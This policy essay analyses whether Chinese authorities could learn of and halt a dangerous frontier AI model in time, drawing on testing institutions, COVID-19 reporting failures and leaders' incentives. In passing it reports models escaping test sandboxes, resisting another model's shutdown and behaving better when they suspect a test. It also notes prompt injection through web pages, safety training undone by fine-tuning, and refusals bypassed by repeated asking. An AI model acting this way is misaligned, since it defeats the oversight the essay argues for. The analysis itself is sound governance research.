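An order to keep a model's weights private helps only if officials give it before the upload, because nobody can recall the weights once strangers have copied them. Officials would therefore have to learn that the model is dangerous while it is still in the lab. Government testers could discover the danger themselves, or someone at the lab could notice it and tell officials.

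Let *t* be the chance that the state's own testers find the danger, *d* the chance that the lab's staff notice it, and *r* the chance that their news then reaches someone with the power to act. If the two routes are independent, the chance that officials learn in time is

1 − (1 − *t*)(1 − *dr*).

With *t* = 0.1, *d* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, that comes to 37%. Better testers (*t* = 0.4) would raise it to 58%, and more forthcoming labs (*r* = 0.9) to 59%. The numbers are invented, but they show that good testers or forthcoming labs could each make up for the lack of the other, so Beijing would be in trouble mainly if it had neither.

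### Who tests models for the state

The CAC probably sees more models than any other agency, because popular chatbots have to pass its review before release. But it mostly sees the provider's own assessment against the 31 listed risks, which are largely about content. Around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with rather little attention to weapons (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). This may be changing. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

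CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, tests models more regularly. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. In July 2025 it published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai as part of its work on the safety of coding models. ChinAI (2026), a newsletter of translations from Chinese, reports that CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. It is unclear whether the two high ratings had any consequences.

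In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks that the state would probably need to know about to the benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and the year's first results were about agents that run on users' devices.

The set-up also limits what CAICT can find. Companies register for the tests, which took place in June and July 2026, and receive certificates afterwards. A company with a worrying model can choose not to register it. CAICT publishes most results without naming the models, so an official in another ministry can't tell which model did badly, although CAICT could presumably say if asked.

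The industry ministry's second project, a benchmark announced in July 2026, looks even less suited to assessing catastrophic risk. One of the ministry's research centres was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. Chen reported that the benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It covers 31 risks in five categories, probably the same list the release gate uses. The planned stress tests might show that a model's safeguards are easy to bypass, but not how much harm the model could do once someone had bypassed them.

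The Shanghai AI Laboratory does test for catastrophic risks. In July 2025 it published an analysis of leading Chinese and American models, using a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. The results for the yellow lines were more mixed:

| Risk area | Where the models stood |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| AI research outside human control | None crossed the yellow line |
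| Self-replication | Most stayed below, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Deception and scheming | Most stayed below, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most crossed it |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it |

These results are old for this field. The reassuring result on cyberattacks can't hold for the strongest Chinese models of late 2026, given what American testers found in Z.ai's. The result on weapons shows that a competent tester may conclude only that it "cannot rule out" a danger, which would be of little help to a minister deciding whether to stop a national champion.

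The laboratory's testing platform, OpenCompass, now covers hundreds of benchmarks. Its director, Zhou Bowen, described a single process for testing models and agents throughout their development at the 2026 conference. Graylin and colleagues think the laboratory's main advantage is that it trains large models itself. Serious testing requires access to a model's intermediate versions and internal workings, and people who build models know how to use both.

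CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in Paris in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the network's main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not test models itself. Several of its members do test models, though the quality of their work is sometimes unclear. Forming a network had the advantage that the government didn't have to choose one institution over the others, but this becomes a drawback in a crisis because no single member is responsible for warning officials.

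### Skill in one place, authority in another

In June 2026 the Asia Society, an American research and cultural organisation, published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The paper describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test frontier models lack the power to demand access to them, and the agencies with that power lack the skill to test them. It concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator".

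The Shanghai laboratory fits the description well. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that it can legally require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also develops competing models, so a company might reasonably hesitate to show it unreleased work, even though it is state-backed.

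The US government has much the same gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which does most of its testing, relies on voluntary agreements and can't block a release. But CAISI's testers work closely with the American labs, and Asia Society saw no sign of comparable integration in China. Since April 2024 the US nuclear security agency has also tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment. Chinese technical institutes don't appear to have the relationships with biosecurity experts and the police that such classified tests would need, so the people who test models there may have little contact with those who have secret knowledge about weapons.

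Officials would also have many models to watch. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence count cited in Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Most are too weak to matter here, so a good testing agency could concentrate on a dozen or so. Open-weight models are harder to monitor because users change them after release. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate ways to assess these models' risks or track their spread, and they want a permanent centre to do both.

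Researchers outside China have made some of the most worrying public findings about Chinese models. The American firm Frontier Security said Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment belonging to the British government's AI Security Institute (Bloomberg, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, 2026). In a University of California study, DeepSeek's V3.1 was among seven Chinese and American models that resisted the shutdown of another model (Fortune, 2026).

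Foreign governments test Chinese models too. The British institute and CAISI jointly examined Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives July 16 as the model's release date and July 27 as the deadline for publishing its weights. Chinese officials can read such assessments. When a model is available online before its weights are published, they could learn of a danger from a quick foreign test in time to stop publication.

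Washington might also warn Beijing privately, through the channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September. Thorbecke doubts this would help much. The channel is for incidents that have already happened, and in the 2023 spy-balloon crisis Beijing declined a Pentagon call on an earlier crisis line.

All of these testers also face the problem that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that, within months, Chinese models had gone from almost never showing this awareness to showing it nearly as much as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a clean result is weaker evidence that it is safe. Testers can partly correct for this if they can read the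 model's reasoning and inspect its internals, but for an unreleased model this again requires the developer's cooperation.

### Models that never leave the lab

For an unreleased model, *t* is probably close to zero, because Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts research and internal use from the release gate (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translation in ETO AGORA). The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) read the article the same way when the measures came out, and thought the final text overall put more emphasis on encouraging development than the April draft had.

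A lab could finish a model in January, use it until July to write code and design a successor, and then file a smaller version with the CAC as a consumer product. The measures wouldn't require the lab to tell the regulator about the stronger model during those six months, when a model that speeds up AI research would do most of that work. The July assessment would cover the product, and officials might not learn of the stronger model from it. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that many in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

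The state has other ways to learn what is happening inside companies. The party's constitution calls for a party branch wherever at least three members work, so every large lab presumably has one. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, which would let the state question the company as a shareholder. Since 2018, the army has had small groups in cities such as Shenzhen that look for commercial breakthroughs and report those that might have military uses. Few of these people would know how to test a model, but a lab's party secretary would probably notice if the engineers were frightened.

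Engineers would have to be alarmed before officials could learn of the danger, and they are less likely to look for a risk they consider unimportant or remote. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and suggested that developers might have to speed up to feel it.

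Other companies are already looking for dangerous behaviour. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a recent paper warning that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy", and MiniMax evidently noticed when its M4 model broke out of its closed environment. So *d* is well above zero at some companies, and whether officials learn of a danger in an internal model then depends almost entirely on *r*. Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular adversarial testing and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, as Zhang Linghan said in an interview that ChinAI quotes.

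### The first weeks of COVID-19

Officials in several places hid cases as SARS spread in 2003, and China's government then built a reporting system that was supposed to make hiding them impossible. From 2004, hospitals could enter a case of a notifiable disease, or of pneumonia with no known cause, directly in an online database. The national Center for Disease Control in Beijing would see the entry within hours, without approval from any mayor or governor. In 2019 the center's director, Gao Fu, said he was confident that there would be no second SARS because the network was so well established.

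Later that year it met the case it was built for:

- On December 27, 2019, a hospital in Wuhan told the district's disease control office about several patients with an unusual pneumonia, after the doctor Zhang Jixian had raised the alarm.
- On December 30, two urgent notices from the city's health commission leaked online. National experts set off for Wuhan the next day.
- On January 3, police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat.
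- For more than a week in January, while the city and the province held their annual political meetings, Wuhan announced no new cases.
- On January 14, the national health minister told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that this was the most severe challenge since SARS.
- On January 20, the government confirmed in public that the virus passed between people.
- On January 23, Wuhan, a city of 11 million, went into lockdown.

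The New York Times reported in March 2020 that hospitals had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national database. Beijing first learned of the outbreak from leaked notices. After experts arrived, local officials still used narrow criteria to count cases, at first requiring a link to one seafood market. The count therefore tended to leave out patients who had caught the virus from somebody else, which hid the evidence that it was spreading between people.

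Of the 27 days between the hospital's report and the lockdown, 18 passed before the health minister's warning. Beijing knew within four days that something was wrong but took two more weeks to grasp how bad it was. Local officials weren't solely to blame. The central government waited another six days before warning the public, according to the Associated Press, which obtained internal documents about the teleconference.

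Once the leaders acted openly, they moved fast. The lockdown began within three days. Builders put up a hospital in about ten days, and more than 40,000 medical workers from other provinces went to Hubei. But Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that taking the same measures one week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66%, and three weeks earlier by 95%.

### How far an AI lab resembles Wuhan

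Local officials would have almost the same incentives in an AI crisis as in a disease outbreak. According to Graylin and colleagues, superiors judge regional leaders on jobs, the growth of business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A famous AI company helps with at least the first three, and news that its model is dangerous threatens all four. Under the emergency law, a company first reports to the county government, whose officials have these incentives. The law does allow reports to skip a level, but the disease database also allowed this.

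Narrow criteria are a problem here too. A company that follows the rules' definition of an incident will report data leaks and forbidden content, but an official who wants to pass on something more unusual has to guess whether superiors would recognise it. Xi made his first known public reference to losing control of AI in a July 2026 speech, but as a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* noted, it isn't clear that China's leaders mean the same danger as AI safety researchers abroad.

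In some ways, Beijing would find it easier to hear from AI labs than from hospitals. It had to hear from thousands of hospitals, but fewer than a dozen companies build the strongest models, and their heads can reach national leaders without going through local officials. Liang Wenfeng met Premier Li Qiang and Xi in early 2025, according to Singer and colleagues. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, and the Asia Society expects warnings that come through the CAC to reach the leadership quickly. If a lab's chief executive wanted to warn Xi's office about a dangerous model, the message would probably get there within a day.

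In other ways, it would be harder for officials to learn of a dangerous AI model than of the outbreak in Wuhan. Patients there went to several hospitals, and dozens of doctors saw them and talked, but the only witnesses to an unreleased model's behavior work for the company. They often hold shares in it and may need official approval to travel abroad. A lab that reports a dangerous model also invites questions about why it built one, whereas the doctors hadn't created the virus they reported. The doctors had seen SARS, or at least read about it, but no lab has had a catastrophe to compare its test results with, so even an honest manager could dismiss an alarming result as a fluke.

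Beijing would therefore probably learn of the danger faster than it did in Wuhan if the head of a lab wanted to report it, and more slowly if the head wanted to keep quiet. In the second case, Beijing would depend on an engineer willing to go around the company, as Li Wenliang's colleagues and the unknown leakers went around the health commission. Wuhan's police withdrew Li's reprimand in March 2020, after he had died of the disease, so his case may not encourage an engineer to come forward.

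### The warnings about OpenClaw

The best evidence that the state can move more quickly is its response to the OpenClaw agent. The industry ministry issued its first warning on February 5, 2026, and the national computer emergency team issued its first in mid-March. The team described several dangers, including web pages with hidden instructions that could trick the agent into leaking data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own advice, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after Chinese users' nickname for running the agent.

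These warnings reached ordinary people. The manual's title drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the emergency team's warning more than 100,000 times. The emergency team later wrote separate guidance for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing the agent safely. Concordia AI expects the episode to speed up China's standards for AI agents considerably.

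Several agencies noticed the same problem and told the public within weeks, which is evidence against the view that Chinese officials always bury bad news about technology. This problem was fairly easy to find and disclose, though. The code was public, so any security researcher could inspect it, and thousands of people were already running it. An Austrian developer had written it, so no Chinese company or local leader had to admit a mistake. Almost six weeks still passed between the first warning and the emergency team's warning in mid-March, which is quick for a software product but slow for a model that could copy itself elsewhere in an afternoon.

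### Drafting experts from labs and universities

A defender of the substitution claim can also reply that Beijing doesn't need a permanent testing agency, because it can assemble one when it has to. It did something like this with doctors in 2020, and it already borrows AI experts for routine work. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai laboratory. The vice-chairs come from CAICT, the computer emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry and the national centre for evaluating information security. At the first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

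So the people with the skill and some of the people with the authority now work together. The priorities that TC260 published in April are more modest. They include agents, guardrails and the grading of AI applications, but nothing specifically about weapons or loss of control. In an emergency, though, the same people could call each other and bring in other experts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that Chinese researchers have published more realistic tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Many people at Chinese universities also know how large models work.

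Engineers may also be able to get around reluctant managers by going through professors. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, and the safety association's leading figures include Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. An engineer who doesn't dare write to a ministry might talk to a former supervisor at Tsinghua who knows whom to tell. Nobody knows how often this happens, but it is at least as plausible a route as the county government.

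Drafting experts would shorten the time between a first alarm and an informed decision. This stage took two weeks in Wuhan. With the developer's full cooperation, a good team might need only a few days to find out what a model can do. Without it, the team would first have to learn how the lab's systems work, and many of the people best able to help would be the staff who built the model or people at competing labs. The team also can't start until somebody raises the alarm, and if the model is used only inside the lab, that still has to be somebody who works there.

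## Whether Chinese leaders would choose to stop

Even if someone at the lab raises the alarm and Xi Jinping's office learns within a day that a new model is dangerous, China's leaders could still let the work continue. Even leaders who aren't reckless might do this, because a halt has drawbacks, the danger is uncertain, and an American company may be building a similar model.

### The choice in numbers

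In an example with invented numbers, Chinese leaders believe that a project has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100, so stopping it avoids an expected loss of 5. Stopping also sets China back by 3 if the Americans pause a comparable project, or by 10 if they carry on and pull ahead. The leaders therefore stop if they expect the Americans to pause, and continue if they expect them to carry on.

In practice they won't be sure what the Americans will do. If *q* is the chance of an American pause, the expected loss from stopping is 10 − 7*q*, which is below 5 only if *q* is above about 71%. The answer also depends heavily on the 5%, which in a real case would come from a few test results and some engineers' judgment.

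| Estimated chance of disaster | What stopping saves | How likely an American pause must be for China to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | China continues even if a pause is certain |
| 5% | 5 | More than 71% |
| 8% | 8 | More than 29% |
| 12% | 12 | China stops whatever the Americans do |

Modest doubt about the engineers' 5% estimate would be enough for a leader to continue. A leader who suspected them of exaggerating and halved the figure would carry on even if the United States firmly promised to pause.

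Doubt can also favor a short halt. Suppose the 5% risk is the average of a three-in-four chance that the model is harmless and a one-in-four chance that it has a 20% risk of causing a disaster. A month's pause costs 1 and lets testers find out which is true. If the model is dangerous, stopping for good costs 10 but prevents an expected loss of 20, so it is worth doing even if the Americans continue. The pause therefore lowers the expected loss from 5 to 3.5 (1 for the pause, plus a quarter of 10). So a short halt can make sense when an indefinite one doesn't, but only if someone can tell the two cases apart within a month, and most of the people able to do so are employed by the developers.

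The example makes stopping look better in one respect, because it assumes that a Chinese halt would remove all the danger. If the American project could cause the same disaster, China would give up just as much by halting alone and still face part of the risk.

### What China would give up

The government has built much of its growth policy on AI. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, Lee (2026) argues that Beijing's industrial policy puts exceptional weight on how fast people adopt AI, not only on how fast the models improve. The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Taking popular models offline would make these targets harder to meet, but stopping work on one unreleased model would barely affect them, since companies could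 still adopt existing models.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing along "other axes of progress" because of Beijing's policy focus and constraints on the industry. If China mainly wants AI that is useful and widespread, it loses less by giving up its most powerful model than a country that expects the first superintelligence to settle everything. The 10 in the example would then be too high. This is probably the best reason to think Beijing might accept a one-sided halt.

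However, the labs' own goals have become more similar. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take human-level general AI seriously, but not yet superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). People with that outlook have a reason to hurry and less reason to fear the outcome.

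Chinese officials want to match American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, so they may also want the ability that makes a model dangerous. Zhou Li, in a September 2026 essay for a Chinese reading club, describes AI as a field in which every major country wants to seize the commanding heights. The essay reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on one part of CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, with a score of 84.5. One score doesn't make the two models equal. But if a test finds that a Chinese model is extremely good at cyberattacks, part of the government will probably be pleased, and the army may be too. Lee finds little evidence in the army's public doctrine of anyone who would argue for restraint, and China made the "intelligentization" of its forces a formal objective in 2019.

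### Whether the Americans would pause too

In an essay on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development that would require China's cooperation. He also warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world and urged Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Two days later China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook". An analyst at the research group Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms (The News International, 2026, *Does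 China agree with US AI safety fears?*).

This rejection is weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese leaders would refuse to stop. Amodei asked China both to slow down and to stay behind, so China would have lost more than the 3 in the example by pausing, even if every American lab had joined in. Beijing could refuse those terms and still halt a Chinese project that its own experts thought dangerous. The rejection is better evidence of how Beijing would treat foreign warnings. If an American company were the first to raise an alarm about a Chinese model, many officials would probably see it as another attempt to hold China back.

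President Trump didn't want a slowdown either. He had said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and before Xi's visit to Washington later that month he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding that this was also China's position. Lee reports that the summit produced two agreements on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence":

- a US–China dialogue on its risks and benefits, due to meet next by November;
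- a communication channel between the two governments for incidents.

Neither China nor the United States agreed to slow AI development. Xi said that AI must remain under human control, and Trump said afterwards that he still intended to outpace China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs recounts. The only specific commitment made public was that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this commitment and added that American labs needed to keep their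 lead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

A promise to keep a human in charge of military strikes doesn't limit what AI either country trains. So at the end of November, Chinese leaders had little reason to expect that Washington would match a Chinese halt. Some American companies had voluntarily paused or delayed training, but Beijing couldn't count on those companies' competitors to do the same.

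Lawfare notes that people in both Washington and Beijing fear a one-sided pause. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) sets out the American argument that America must slow down but can't, because China would have to slow down too and won't. People in Beijing presumably reason in much the same way about America.

If both countries face the losses in the example, each gains 2 by pausing when the other also pauses (it avoids a loss of 5 but takes a loss of 3), and loses 5 by pausing alone. Neither would then want to restart once both had paused, but neither would want to stop first while both were racing. Which happens depends on what each expects the other to do, so the belief that China won't slow down can help make it true. The new dialogue could change these expectations, but only if each side could check that the other had stopped.

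People inside the labs feel the same pressure. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to match him at his own specialty within a year. He writes that if he delayed his company's training, other companies' models would still end his career, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so halting every Chinese lab wouldn't remove all of this pressure.

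### Which dangers would frighten the leaders

The strongest incentive to stop is the survival of party rule. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to an AI beyond human control by simply shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. This is probably right about a system that is visibly out of control inside China, because the leaders would be defending their own position and hardly anyone would argue for patience.

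If a model has only done badly in a test, the leaders first have to believe in the danger, and the dangers they worry about most are political. Lee describes the American debate as safety versus speed and the Chinese debate as control versus speed, where control means the party's command over information, data and social order. State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on six kinds of AI risk on the same weekend as Amodei's. Chen began with political security. Hostile forces could use synthetic video and automated accounts to wage "public-opinion warfare", and a convincing fake about a senior leader might cause unrest. Chen proposed stronger party leadership, tighter rules for data and online information, better monitoring of risks and more domestic technology, but not a slowdown.

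Past interventions fit this order of priorities. The law professor Angela Zhang writes in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that ByteDance's news app Toutiao temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores in April 2018 for circulating inappropriate content. By February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's launch, authorities had forbidden Tencent and Ant Group to build ChatGPT into their platforms. A chatbot that insulted the party would probably be offline within hours. A model that gives good advice on growing a pathogen also threatens party rule, since an epidemic could cause far more unrest than a fake video, but leaders would need several more steps of reasoning to see this.

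The party appears to be starting to take those steps. Its decision at the Third Plenum, a major policy meeting in 2024, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". An interview by the China Media Project describes this as the first direct reference to AI safety at such a high level that meant public safety rather than safe content. In January 2026 People's Daily, the party's newspaper, published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

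In November *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China scholar Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. On November 27 *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter piece on the same subject, which described frontier models as already showing signs of escaping human constraint. It also conceded that no single country's safety controls and emergency response are adequate for such risks, which weakens the case that the Chinese state could handle an AI crisis alone. But the journal article did not call for slower development, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change in policy.

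Concern among senior experts may matter more in an actual decision, because the leaders would ask these experts whether to believe the engineers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows several senior figures' comments over the years and finds them broadly reasonable in recognizing dangers but sometimes vague on the details. General concern would make the leaders more likely to listen to a warning, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the chance of disaster is 2% or 12%, and their decision may depend on that difference. Lee also thinks that China's frontier-risk community has far less institutional authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies.

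Kyle Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, offers a more hopeful comparison. Chinese policymakers didn't always take climate change seriously, but that changed in the late 2000s. Chan argues that they now believe in the danger, because if they cared only about energy security, they wouldn't be working so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. He concludes that AI safety also has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The comparison suggests that Chinese leaders can come to take a danger seriously, but it is less encouraging about a crisis, when they might have only days to change their minds. China also gained a huge export industry from clean technology, whereas halting a training run earns nothing.

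### Leniency and crackdown

Beijing's strictness with its technology companies has varied widely from year to year. Angela Zhang describes a sweeping crackdown between 2020 and 2022, when regulators opened cases and imposed penalties with unprecedented speed and frightened off many investors. By early 2023 the economy was in a slump, and the government became more lenient to restore confidence. Zhang argues that the generative AI rules of that year gave the public little protection and served mainly to signal support for the industry. Such leniency risks a regulatory lag, during which problems could grow into accidents and even disasters.

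Singer and Sheehan, who trace these swings to how strong China's leaders felt, divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | How leaders saw China's technology | The economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Steady growth of about 6.5% | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Looser rules |
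| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Unsettled |

The crackdown is good evidence that Chinese leaders can accept large economic losses, even when that means sacrificing successful companies. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and largely destroyed a for-profit tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. But the economy was growing fast at the time, and no foreign rival gained much from the end of private tutoring in China, so the loss they accepted was more like the 3 in the example than the 10.

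A bigger worry is that, if the pattern of swings holds, Beijing is most lenient when it feels behind, which is also when labs are under the most pressure to skip tests. The same warning might lead to an immediate halt in a confident year and a request for more evidence two years later, largely regardless of how dangerous the model was. Since 2025, technological confidence and economic weakness have pulled in opposite directions for the first time in this history, so the pattern doesn't clearly predict how Beijing would respond to a crisis now.

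### Who would advise them

The leaders would rely on officials to estimate the danger, and many of those officials have a stake in the answer. Zhang points out that the Chinese government makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. It therefore lacks a strong commitment to strict regulation, and American chip restrictions have further weakened its incentive to regulate by intensifying the rivalry.

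Lee describes the Ministry of State Security and the CAC as favouring control and the state planner and the industry ministry as favouring speed, but notes that these roles overlap. The industry ministry, for example, is central to the AI+ initiative and is also developing a safety benchmark. If it reported that a leading model was too dangerous to use, it would make its own adoption targets harder to reach. Local officials, who compete to build computing centres and show off AI projects, have even less reason to recommend a halt.

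Companies can influence regulators too. The CAC's draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could have done. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version three months later was much softer. Singer and Sheehan describe this as a sensible correction. In a crisis, though, these companies could use the same contacts to argue that their engineers were overreacting.

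A defender of the substitution claim can answer that regulators' independence matters less in China because Xi makes the final decision. An independent agency is useful where politicians might overrule it to please a company, but Jack Ma's wealth and fame didn't save Ant's share listing. This is a good reply about power, since Xi can overrule any ministry, but he would still need someone to explain why the model is dangerous. Few of the officials in a position to tell him work mainly on preventing such disasters.

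### What would lead to harsher measures

The Cairo Review gives five conditions under which it expects Beijing to take harsher control of a lab. Four are mainly about power. The fifth, a major safety or political incident, is only partly about technical danger in Chinese AI. The essay's examples of such an incident include serious cyber misuse and help with biological weapons, but also large-scale social instability. Each example is something a model would already have done before Beijing stepped in, and none is an alarming test result.

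The same essay's list for Washington begins instead with a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for instance by making biological engineering much easier, especially if the lab admits that a general release would be unsafe. The list for Beijing includes a dangerous threshold only in the condition that the essay calls perhaps the most important, in which the Americans cross it while China depends on private firms with other priorities. On this account, a dangerous new capability in an American lab could lead Washington to restrain that lab and Beijing to push its own labs harder.

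The essay dates from June 2026, before Xi's speech on human control and the warning in *Qiushi*, so a list of conditions written in December might give more weight to technical danger. Even if one of the conditions were met, Beijing would probably start with tighter licensing, compulsory government access and control over who gets computing power, according to The Cairo Review. A lab could keep training its model under all three measures.

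## What a halt could still prevent once danger is visible

If China's leaders do order a halt, the harm it prevents depends mainly on how far the model has got by then. The table assumes the developer obeys at once.

| Where the model is | Misuse by outsiders | Loss of control | Danger inside the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Works | Works if the model has not got out of the lab's computers | Works, if the order also covers earlier versions |
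| Trained but not released | Works unless thieves have a copy | Works on the same condition | Partly fails: a successor may already exist |
| Online service | Partly fails: users keep what they already got | Fails if the system has spread to other machines | Fails if the order covers only the public service |
| Open weights | Fails | Fails for every copy outside the lab | Stops this lab, but others can carry on |

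State power is most useful in the first two rows, where one order to one company can still end the danger. The main exceptions are stolen models and models that have helped build a successor. A stolen copy is out of reach, although fewer people have it than if the lab had published the weights. If a model has spent six months writing code for its successor, switching it off leaves the code and the half-trained successor in place, so officials would have to know to ask about those too.

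Once the model is an online service, shutting it down ends further misuse, but anyone who has already obtained working attack code still has it. An AI agent that customers have connected to their own systems may also have opened accounts or started programs on other machines, and these stay active after the developer's servers shut down. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Addressing danger inside the lab requires a separate order, because closing a public app doesn't stop the company's engineers from using the same model or a stronger one.

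### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are a set of files, and every download makes a complete copy. A 2-trillion-parameter model that takes up 2 terabytes would download in under five hours over a one-gigabit connection. The files send no information back to the developer, and whoever has them can run them offline, alter them or pass them on. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, control their access or withdraw the model.

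Beijing could order Chinese websites to delete the model files, which would slow down casual users in China. The order would do little to stop people abroad. Stanford HAI notes that users around the world, including in the United States, are increasingly adopting Chinese models. The people most worth stopping are also the least likely to delete their copies at a foreign government's request.

The model's built-in safeguards don't offer much protection either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that users can retrain an open-weight model for harmful purposes or undo its earlier safety training. Researchers have tried to make models resist this, but the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse these techniques. One reason is that safety training tends to leave the underlying abilities intact.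 *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research showing that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" on top of them. Sometimes attackers don't need to retrain the model at all. When DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

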